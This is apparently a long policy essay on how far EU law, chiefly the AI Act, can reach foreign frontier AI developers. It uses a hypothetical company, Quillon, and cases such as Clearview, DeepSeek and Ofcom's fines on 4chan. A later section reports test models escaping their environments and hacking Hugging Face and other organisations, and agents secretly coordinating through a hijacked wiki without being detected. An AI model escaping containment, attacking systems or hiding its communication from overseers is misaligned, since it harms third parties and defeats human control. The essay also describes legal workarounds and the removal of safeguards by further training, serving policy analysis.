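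Quintais thinks EU law already applies if a developer scrapes websites (copies them automatically) in a way that has a clear connection to EU territory. But a developer may train on a collection that someone else scraped, and organisations that only compile such collections have no duties under the Act. Poesen considers two other tests, the location of the server that held the work and the developer's country of residence. Either would let somebody choose the law by moving, so he suggests looking at where the infringement has its effects.

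The EU's voluntary code of practice avoids the dispute by asking companies to promise compliance. Quintais, writing about the code's first draft, preferred this approach to extending copyright law across borders. But companies can decline, as xAI did when it signed the chapter on safety but not the one on copyright.

None of this exempts Quillon from its safety duties for a model it sells in the EU. Internal testing before any release is a harder case.

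### Foreign servers and imported outputs

Yew and colleagues sort the ways around the AI Act into three tiers. A company can try to stay outside the Act's scope, fit into one of its exemptions, or get its product into a category with lighter duties. They include only conduct that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose and saves money. Location matters mainly in the first tier, where a company keeps its AI away from the EU market but still earns money from people there.

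Moving servers out of the EU, one suggested way to escape the Act, should achieve very little. The Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, wherever their computers are, and providers that sell in the EU.

The more promising methods put a person or another program between the AI and the European customer. Suppose the hospital in Turin sends job applications to a contractor in Singapore. An AI system there scores the applicants, and an employee looks at the scores and sends the hospital a recommendation. The contractor could argue that the hospital uses a human decision, not an AI system's output. Yew and colleagues also describe a technical version, in which several AI models abroad label a video, a simple rule-based program merges the labels into one tag, and only the tag reaches the EU.

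Recital 22 of the Act extends the law to foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, proposes a test for outsourced work like the contractor's. If giving the hospital the system itself would count as placing it on the EU market, the hospital is using the output in the EU. On that test, an employee who merely passes on the scores should make no difference, but one who interviews the applicants and often disagrees with the system would give the contractor a much better argument.

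Bartylla finds it harder to say whether the Act should apply when a foreign company uses AI for its own purposes, for example when an American firm ranks applicants for a job in Turin from its headquarters. Where another EU law already deals with a similar risk, as employment and data protection law do here, he would let the reach of that law decide, rather than ask only whether someone in the EU is at risk. Where a system controls a physical place, only the location of that place would count. On his reading, the Act would therefore not apply to AI that controls the cooling of a data centre in Singapore, even if Italian hospitals relied on the data centre and a failure could endanger patients in Turin.

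The rule on outputs does not extend to models, so a developer may avoid the duties on models if it sells European customers reports written by its model but gives them no access to the model itself. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, limit this possibility by treating a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it internally for something essential to a service for others.

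Yew and colleagues admit that courts may reject some of the methods they describe, and they recommend that the EU clarify that such arrangements fall under the Act. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 or add 17% to development costs, which may tempt the maker of a specialised tool to try these methods. Quillon would gain much less from them. It cannot have an employee in Singapore pass on its chatbot's answers to millions of Europeans who expect them in seconds, and losing those customers would cost far more than complying.

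### Open weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model on their own computers. If Quillon uploads its model's weights from California to a public website where people in the EU can download them, the model counts as placed on the EU market under the Commission's guidelines. The Act's open-source exemptions do not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

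The main difficulty is enforcement. The AI Office can make Quillon take down its own copy, but thousands of people may already have downloaded the model, and a company that only hosts the unmodified weights generally doesn't become the model's provider. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while people use it. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major commercial provider already uses. But the ratings are for models run by such a provider, and the controls are less effective when people run the model themselves. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it further. An authority therefore needs to examine an open-weight model before its release.

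A developer can try to avoid the EU's rules by excluding the EU from a model's licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4 grants no rights to companies based in the EU, and Tencent has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for some of its Hunyuan models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU is not responsible if someone else brings the model there. Instead, the company that builds the model into a European product counts as its provider. If the start-up in Lisbon ignored such a licence, it could take on duties designed for a frontier laboratory without the training records needed to fulfil them. Excluding the EU therefore moves responsibility to a company that is easier for regulators to reach but much less able to make the model safe.

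### Keeping a model out of Europe

Giving a model to a few selected partners is different from withholding it from the EU altogether. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, so supplying the model commercially to a single bank in Milan can place it on the market.

Anthropic tried selective release with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to chosen organisations in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. It released the successor, Mythos 5, to approved partners in June. European officials mostly worried about being left out, because a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wanted to test it.

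The US government then showed how much power a home state can have. In mid-June, an American export order led Anthropic to halt access to Mythos 5 and to its more widely available model, Fable 5. People in Europe called the halt a "wake-up call", according to Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version while ENISA was cut off. Two weeks after the halt, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026).

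ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months, so they would have begun around the release of the preview. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and said OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties on models had begun a month earlier, which may have helped, but the spokesman did not mention them. His statement also left open whether Anthropic had placed Mythos on the EU market.

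For those five months, Europe depended on decisions by the US government and a company in San Francisco. The AI Act gives the AI Office ways to restrict a model, but no general right to demand that a company offer one.

### Companies with nothing in Europe

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from billions of photographs it had copied from the internet, including photographs of Europeans. It sells searches mainly to American police forces and has no office in the EU. The GDPR applies to it anyway, according to five European authorities, because it monitors people in Europe:

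- Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France later added €5.2 million because it had not complied.
- Britain fined it about £7.5 million the same year.
- The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

The EU fines come to almost €96 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company maintains that EU law does not apply to it. The Dutch authority said it would examine whether it could hold the directors personally liable. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A criminal case could at least make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe.

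Clearview challenged the British fine and won at first. In 2023 a tribunal held that the British regulator had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security bodies, whose activities lay outside the law's scope. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that a private company does not share its customers' exemption and that collecting and indexing people's photographs was related to monitoring their behaviour. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider the fine itself. This ruling came more than three years after the fine, and if the fine is upheld, the regulator would still have to find assets from which to collect it.

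Authorities have had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service. Lawsuits in the company's own country also led to a settlement, which a federal judge in Chicago approved in March 2025. It gives people in the database a claim to 23% of the company's value, a share then worth about $50 million.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment, had many more users in Europe, which gave authorities another target. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with people's data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, and the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. People who had already installed the app could keep using it.

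That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner took a more formal route and reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. She believed DeepSeek was sending Germans' data to China unlawfully, and the company had not withdrawn the app when she asked. Apple and Google both have large businesses in the EU and had to examine the report, but the law let them decide how to act on it. A fine against DeepSeek would probably have been harder to enforce.

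DeepSeek has cooperated with at least one European authority. In January 2026, Italy's competition authority closed a case about the chatbot's false answers after the company promised clearer warnings. DeepSeek may have wanted to keep its Italian users, or it may have agreed because the warnings were easy to add.

App stores also control only the app. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, and within days of the release American companies such as Microsoft were offering the model on their own servers. This largely resolved the Italian complaint, because people could use R1 without sending their data to China. If the problem had been that R1 helped people hack into hospitals' computers, each new host would have made it worse.

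### When the home state resists

Britain's Online Safety Act covers foreign services that people in Britain use. Ofcom, the British regulator, has applied it to 4chan, an American message board with no staff or assets in Britain. After 4chan refused to provide information, Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 and added daily penalties. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for lacking age checks.

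4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that the British demands violated their constitutional rights. On 15 September 2026 the judge dismissed the case because Ofcom, as part of a foreign government, is immune from such suits. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States. But he wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

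Being based in the US may give a provider strong protection from foreign penalties. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne is the lawyer for 4chan, which still refuses to comply, and his title exaggerates Ofcom's position. Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money.

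Ofcom's wider record of collecting fines is also poor. By early October it had imposed 31 fines, worth more than £7 million, on 11 providers. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total (Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*). Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, points out that most of these cases involved small foreign services. Some of these services had deliberately incorporated in places where the company register reveals little. Griffiths expects large companies with British assets to pay more readily.

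Even unpaid fines can change what providers do. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) cites a report that of the nine providers that had not paid their fines, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. Ofcom can ask a court to block a site that keeps breaking the law, but not one whose only remaining offence is an unpaid fine, and it wants Parliament to change that. Open defiance may be rare. According to Byrne, only four of roughly 200 American platforms that received Ofcom's orders refused to comply, and all four were his clients.

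Quillon could use the rule on foreign penalties too, without having to show that an AI Act fine restricted free speech. But the rule protects only the assets a company keeps in the United States. Unlike 4chan, a developer with European offices, bank accounts and customers who owe it money would have a lot to lose.

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom and let Americans sue foreign regulators over censorship orders. Neither has become law. An order about what a chatbot may say on political subjects would fit the description of censorship much better than an order to withdraw a model that helps with cyberattacks.

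The US government also pressures European regulators directly. In February 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries that tax or fine American technology companies in ways he considered unfair. After the Commission fined X that December, the US trade representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, among them the AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had promoted the Digital Services Act.

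It is hard to tell how well this has worked. The Commission has since imposed two fines under that act, on Temu and AliExpress, which belong to Chinese groups. But it also issued preliminary findings against Meta in November 2026, so it has not stopped pursuing American companies. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI while Washington was complaining about European regulation, but dozens of large European companies had also asked for a delay, and the duties on frontier models stayed in force. Because enforcement is centralised, a foreign government that wants to stop a case about a frontier model has to persuade only the Commission.

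### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that operates under the law of another. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg so that its government could keep running if an attack disabled its computers at home. The agreement between the two countries bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the premises without Estonia's permission.

Saudi Arabia has proposed to make a business of hosting data under foreign law. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three kinds of hub. In the first, a foreign government would host its own data under its own law. In the second, a company would run the data centre under the law of a foreign state that had made an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In the third, a provider in Saudi Arabia would host customers' content under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government had designated, which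 would need less diplomacy than the other two.

The draft would mainly reassure foreign customers that Saudi authorities could not demand their data. It would do little to help a company avoid safety rules abroad. If Quillon ran its model in a Saudi hub under American law and sold access in Italy, the AI Act would apply just as it would if the servers were in Singapore. A hub could matter more in an emergency that required someone to physically shut down a dangerous model, because Saudi police might lack the legal authority to enter and the state whose law applied would have no police there.

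No public evidence shows that an AI provider uses a data embassy to avoid safety rules. Developers do want to build in the Gulf, and in November 2025 xAI and the Saudi company Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. But cheap energy and Saudi capital are enough to explain such a project, even without any special legal status.

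## Do these structures weaken enforcement against harm from frontier models?

There is a serious case that these structures weaken enforcement. Ireland took years to produce draft decisions against large platforms, Malta still shields its casinos from refund orders, and foreign companies with no assets in Europe have ignored European fines. Enforcement could be even harder for frontier AI, because the few companies that build the most capable models are mostly American and learn what a new model can do in their own laboratories, often long before release. If someone used Quillon's model to shut down hospitals in Turin, Italy could not order the company to withdraw it under the AI Act, and probably could not have required its own safety tests beforehand. It would have to rely on the AI Office in Brussels, which would need Quillon to disclose information from California. The AI Office might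 not start asking questions until after patients had died.

The best argument that these structures don't weaken enforcement is that a frontier developer gains very little by choosing one member state over another. The AI Act's duties on models apply to every provider that supplies a model in the EU, "wherever based", as Slaughter and May put it, and only the Commission enforces them. If Quillon moved from Dublin to Valletta, the Commission would still enforce its duties. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU considers the Act powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or bans.

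This reply deals well with lenient member states, but it is less convincing about unreleased models and laboratories outside the EU. Both became practical problems in the summer of 2026.

### Models that left their test environments

In mid-July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. The company did not know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and compromised part of the platform (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Ten days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported a similar admission from Anthropic, whose models had hacked three other organisations during tests.

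In a third episode, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when OpenAI sent it. The timing matters because the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" and the incident happened in the spring.

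The Commission's first public response was mild. On 31 July senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026)). Two days later the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine model providers, and it used this power before the end of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies, but said that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact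 with them.

By October, OpenAI and Anthropic were known to be among the companies under scrutiny. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Brussels had demanded information from both over the attacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of the Act's limits. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Among other things, the Office wanted to know whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

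The Commission's further questions in November suggest what the voluntary documents lacked. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company that volunteers an account of its failures can choose which incidents to include, but the Commission can fine it for answering a formal request incompletely or misleadingly.

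The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or found that either company had broken the law.

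### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption lets companies experiment without regulatory paperwork on models that may never leave the laboratory, and does little harm if the models stay there.

Article 55 gives the providers of models with systemic risk four duties:

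- to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

Lawyers disagree about whether these duties covered the summer's tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes. Küsters similarly concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that there was no clear channel for reporting the breach to the AI Office, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Both have support in the Act's preamble, under which the duties on models should apply once a provider has placed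 the model on the market. OpenAI notified the EU of the breach anyway, according to Euractiv.

A Commission official quoted in the Euronews report offered a different interpretation, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

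The comparison is sensible as policy, but the text of the Act gives it little support. The Act defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market, but this definition describes the kind of danger that providers must manage. The Act starts to apply to a model's provider when the company supplies the model in the EU, and an agent that breaks out has not been supplied to anyone. Article 2(8) also withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so it does not fit an agent's accidental escape onto the internet well.

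The Commission has a better argument based on the models that a company already sells. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and later versions trained from it are still the same model. A company that sells a model in Europe would therefore have to manage the risks of developing it further, including the risk that a new version escapes.

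How far this argument applies to the Hugging Face breach depends on which models were involved. OpenAI said the main one was an internal research model that it never released. If that model came from a separate training run, OpenAI could argue that it had no duties for it. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that another of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI cannot easily claim the exemption for it. OpenAI could reply that Article 55 requires this kind of testing, so the Commission would have to object to the poor containment and not to the test.

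No court has ruled on the question. For a company that tests in California, the three interpretations would have these results under the AI Act:

| Interpretation | Nothing escapes | The model escapes and attacks a hospital in Turin | The model escapes and harms only a firm in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All testing before release is exempt | No duties | No duties | No duties |
| The Act applies once an escape affects the EU market | No duties | The Act applies after the escape | Probably no duties |
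| Companies must manage the risks of developing models they sell in the EU | A duty to take precautions, at least for new versions of a released model | A fine is possible if the precautions were inadequate | A fine is possible, but a risk to the EU is harder to prove |

Under the official's interpretation, the outcome depends partly on luck. Quillon could run two tests equally carelessly and face an investigation only over the one that happened to reach a European victim. The AI Office would also have no basis for checking the precautions beforehand. The interpretation based on development would let the AI Office ask about containment before anything went wrong, wherever the laboratory was, but would not cover a developer that sells nothing in the EU.

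The exemption would protect a laboratory in Dublin just as well as one in California, so it does not itself reward testing abroad. Quillon could use it without leaving the EU by keeping a model internal for longer. Testing abroad mainly affects which other authorities can act. Irish police could search a laboratory in Dublin after a break-in, but they would need American help to obtain evidence from California.

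American authorities have responded to the incidents too. According to Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from both companies on 14 October. A non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### Three harms and what would follow

The delays in this table are rough estimates. They assume that the AI Office works about as fast as it has since August, and that fines take about as long as the Commission's first fines under the Digital Services Act.

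| | Released model used in a cyberattack | Break-out during testing in California | Modified open-weight model hosted outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Incident report, complaint or expert alert | Disputed, perhaps only the company's own disclosure | The attack, which nobody may have a duty to report |
| Authority | AI Office for the provider, police for the attacker | AI Office if the Act applies, American authorities in any case | AI Office for the original developer, police for the attacker and host |
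| Sanction | Restriction or withdrawal, and a fine of up to 3% of turnover | The same maximum fine if the Act applies, but there is no product to withdraw | A fine for the original developer, but no recall of the copies |
| Likely delay | Days for a report, weeks or months for a restriction, over two years for a fine | Five or six months to open a case, then two years or more | Over two years for a fine, with no way to stop every copy |

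#### A released model used in an attack

Suppose a criminal uses Quillon's chatbot to attack the hospital in Turin. Quillon may find the attack in its records, or it may not learn of it until the police call. The hospital probably won't know which model the attacker used, just as Hugging Face didn't at first.

Once Quillon knows of a serious incident, it has to report it. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 for serious harm to people's health or property. A company that has not signed the code only has to meet the Act's vaguer standard of "without undue delay". Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI Office might also learn of the danger from the Scientific Panel,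 which can formally alert it to a risk. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) describes the panel as an advisory body of 60 independent experts.

The AI Office could then demand documents, test the model and request that Quillon restrict or withdraw it. The Act sets no minimum waiting period, so the office could do this quickly in an emergency. But it would need some evidence that the model had made a real difference to the attack and was likely to do so again. An attack alone does not prove a violation, because the Act requires Quillon to assess and reduce the risk, not to prevent every misuse. Quillon could meanwhile block the attacker's account within minutes, so its own monitoring would matter more on that Friday night than anything the AI Office could do.

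Jurisdiction matters little here because Quillon sells the model in Europe, the duties clearly apply, and the company has customers there to lose. The delay comes from the investigation, which would take time even if Quillon were based in Italy.

#### A break-out from a laboratory abroad

Suppose instead that an unreleased model escapes from Quillon's laboratory in California and breaks into the hospital by itself. Whether Quillon must report the incident is now in dispute. Even if it does, the AI Office's strongest power, having a model withdrawn from the market, is useless because this model is not on the market. The Act gives the office no express power to stop a company from training or testing a model.

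In the real case, the company took the quickest measure. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) records that OpenAI halted development and testing of its advanced models for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. That was a substantial step for a company with close competitors, but OpenAI decided when to start and end the pause.

Timing is another obstacle to a fine for the Hugging Face breach. The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the breach happened about two weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine violations on 2 August 2026. OpenAI could argue that a penalty for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that the company's precautions had remained inadequate after 2 August, or that the company had answered its questions badly.

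Some incidents may never reach the authorities. Küsters notes that OpenAI's monitoring did not detect its agents' unauthorised coordination before the breach. It came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. The Next Web points out that no reporting deadline obviously applies when a model misbehaves without causing measurable damage. Yet such incidents are the most useful to report, because the company and the AI Office still have time to respond.

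#### A modified model on a foreign server

The third harm starts with a model whose weights Quillon has published. Someone downloads it, trains it a little further to remove its safeguards, and rents it to criminals from a server outside the EU. One of the criminals uses it to attack the hospital.

Quillon appears to be the only party with duties under the AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who made the model dangerous may therefore have no duties as a provider, though hacking laws could still apply.

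The AI Office could fine Quillon if the company should have foreseen this before publishing the weights, but the criminals would keep their copy.

Some dangerous models could escape these duties altogether. Slaughter and May point out that only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk. A specialised model that finds security flaws in critical software may therefore fall outside the category, however dangerous it is, and the Commission could not add it by designating it individually.

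The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, expects that a model capable of the Hugging Face breach will soon fit on an ordinary hard drive. It also notes that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to reconstruct the attack, and it wants small companies to have such tools for their own defence. A rule that kept these models out of Europe would hurt European defenders, but criminals using foreign servers could ignore it.

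### Which weaknesses come from jurisdiction?

To isolate the effect of location, suppose Quillon moved everything to Brussels, including its laboratories, servers and bank accounts. The EU could then collect any fine. Belgian police could enter the laboratory in an emergency, and a court could seize evidence of an escape. The US government would also have less reason to defend the company. These advantages matter most against developers that have little to lose in Europe.

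But much would stay the same. The research exemption would still apply to Quillon's tests. The AI Office still could not inspect the laboratory in a case about the duties on models. Published weights would remain on thousands of computers. In the three cases above, jurisdiction clearly weakens enforcement against the foreign host and somewhat weakens it against the foreign laboratory, but it makes little difference for a model that Quillon sells openly in Europe.

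Some of the remaining weaknesses exist because the system is new. The Commission has had its powers only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests within four weeks, which is quick for EU enforcement, but it has not yet fined a model provider or taken a model off the market. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

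Staff and expertise are a more lasting problem. In late July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil described the new staff as already joining, but Soares makes clear that the posts were still only proposed. If between 5 and 15 companies provide models with systemic risk, the safety team has roughly three to eight people for each. That may be enough to question a company closely, but the team also has other work, and several incidents in one summer could easily occupy all of them.

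The office also has to take much of what companies report on trust. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. Researchers who can do this are scarce, and an AI company can usually pay them more than the Commission can. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times has reported that the AI Office is still building the technical knowledge it needs. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

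Wherever a company is based, fines come after the harm, so they can prevent it only if companies expect them and change their behaviour in advance. A company may accept even the maximum fine to release a valuable model several months earlier. Losing the European market would cost it much more, but the Commission would find that hard to impose if thousands of European businesses relied on the model.

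Trade pressure is partly a matter of jurisdiction because it arises from the leading developers being American. After the Commission announced in July that it would fine Google €890 million under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". No public evidence shows that such threats have slowed the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that formal proceedings are close suggest that the threats have not stopped it. But the New York Times found the Commission's leaders undecided about tightening AI regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical consequences of acting alone.

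Having a single enforcer makes this pressure more dangerous. Other data protection authorities could outvote Ireland, but if the Commission decides a case against a model's provider is not worth a trade dispute, no other authority in the EU can enforce the duties on models in its place.

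## Which remedies would close the gaps, and at what cost?

The Commission already enforces the duties on frontier models throughout the EU, so most of the proposed remedies concern foreign laboratories and models that anyone can copy. One remedy would give some power back to the member states.

### Liability where the victim lives

Victims can sue a company without waiting for a regulator to act. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, even when customers use it only through the cloud. The directive covers products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products, but a substantial update can make an existing AI system count as a new product.

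Suppose that the attack on the hospital in Turin disables a ward's monitors and a patient suffers brain damage. The patient has to prove the damage, a defect in Quillon's product and the link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive makes this easier to prove in several ways:

- If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order Quillon to disclose evidence. If Quillon does not comply, the court presumes a defect.
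- The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the model works internally.

Quillon may rebut any of these presumptions. It can't reduce its liability by pointing out that a criminal also contributed to the damage, but it could argue that the public is not entitled to expect a model that nobody can misuse. It could also cite the preamble, which excludes information from the EU's definition of a product. A chatbot that only explained how to attack a hospital arguably supplied information. That argument would be much weaker for an AI agent that carried out the attack itself.

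The hospital cannot claim under the directive, because only natural persons can, and not for property or data that they use professionally. It would have to sue under other Italian law and would normally have to prove that Quillon was at fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive was meant for such cases. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Its disclosure rule might not have helped the hospital, because a general chatbot is often not a high-risk system.

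#### Whose law applies, and who pays

The EU's Rome II Regulation, not the directive, determines which country's law applies to claims outside contracts. For defective products, courts normally apply the law of the country where the victim lives, if the company marketed the product there. The patient in Turin could therefore rely on Italian law wherever Quillon was based, much as *Wunner* let Austrian gamblers rely on Austrian law. A clause in Quillon's terms choosing Californian law would not bind the patient, who never agreed to those terms. If Quillon had not marketed the product in Italy, a court could apply the law of another country where it had. For a test model that Quillon had not marketed anywhere, a court would probably follow the general rule and apply the law of the place where the damage occurred.

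The directive also gives the patient someone in Europe to sue, because if the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and authorised representative are liable too. Quillon's Dublin subsidiary would probably count as the importer, and an Irish court would normally have to enforce an Italian judgment against it. If Quillon closed the Dublin office, the patient could try to sue the representative that the AI Act requires. The directive goes further than the AI Act here, but if the representative were a small compliance firm, it could not pay compensation for many brain injuries, and the directive does not require it to carry insurance.

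The patient could also try to collect in California, where courts generally enforce foreign judgments for compensation but not foreign fines, so a victim has a better chance of collecting there than the Commission does. A criminal who rents out a modified model from an unknown server would also be liable, but would probably be impossible to find.

Member states have been slow to write the directive into national law. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Italy was among 12 states with a draft, Ireland had taken only initial steps, and Malta had made no known progress. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government still had not sent parliament a bill (Januschewsky 2026, in *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until a state implements the directive, a victim cannot sue a private company directly under it,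 though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. A company would not benefit from Malta's delay by moving there, because an Italian victim would still rely on Italian law.

Some national differences will remain. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland will not allow this defence. It could be a powerful defence for a new kind of model.

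The main objection to going further is that Europe already has enough rules. In an October debate in the European Parliament, Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, argued that the AI Act was a full rulebook, while Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. One reply is that the AI Act lets the Commission fine Quillon but does not compensate the hospital. Liability also does not prescribe how a company builds its models. But it does make companies pay for insurance and lawyers, which is harder for a start-up than for Quillon. No company could pay for a large enough disaster, so the threat of damages is least effective at deterring the worst harms.

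### Duties before release

The Product Liability Directive offers little help if an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The AI Act's research exemption creates a similar gap.

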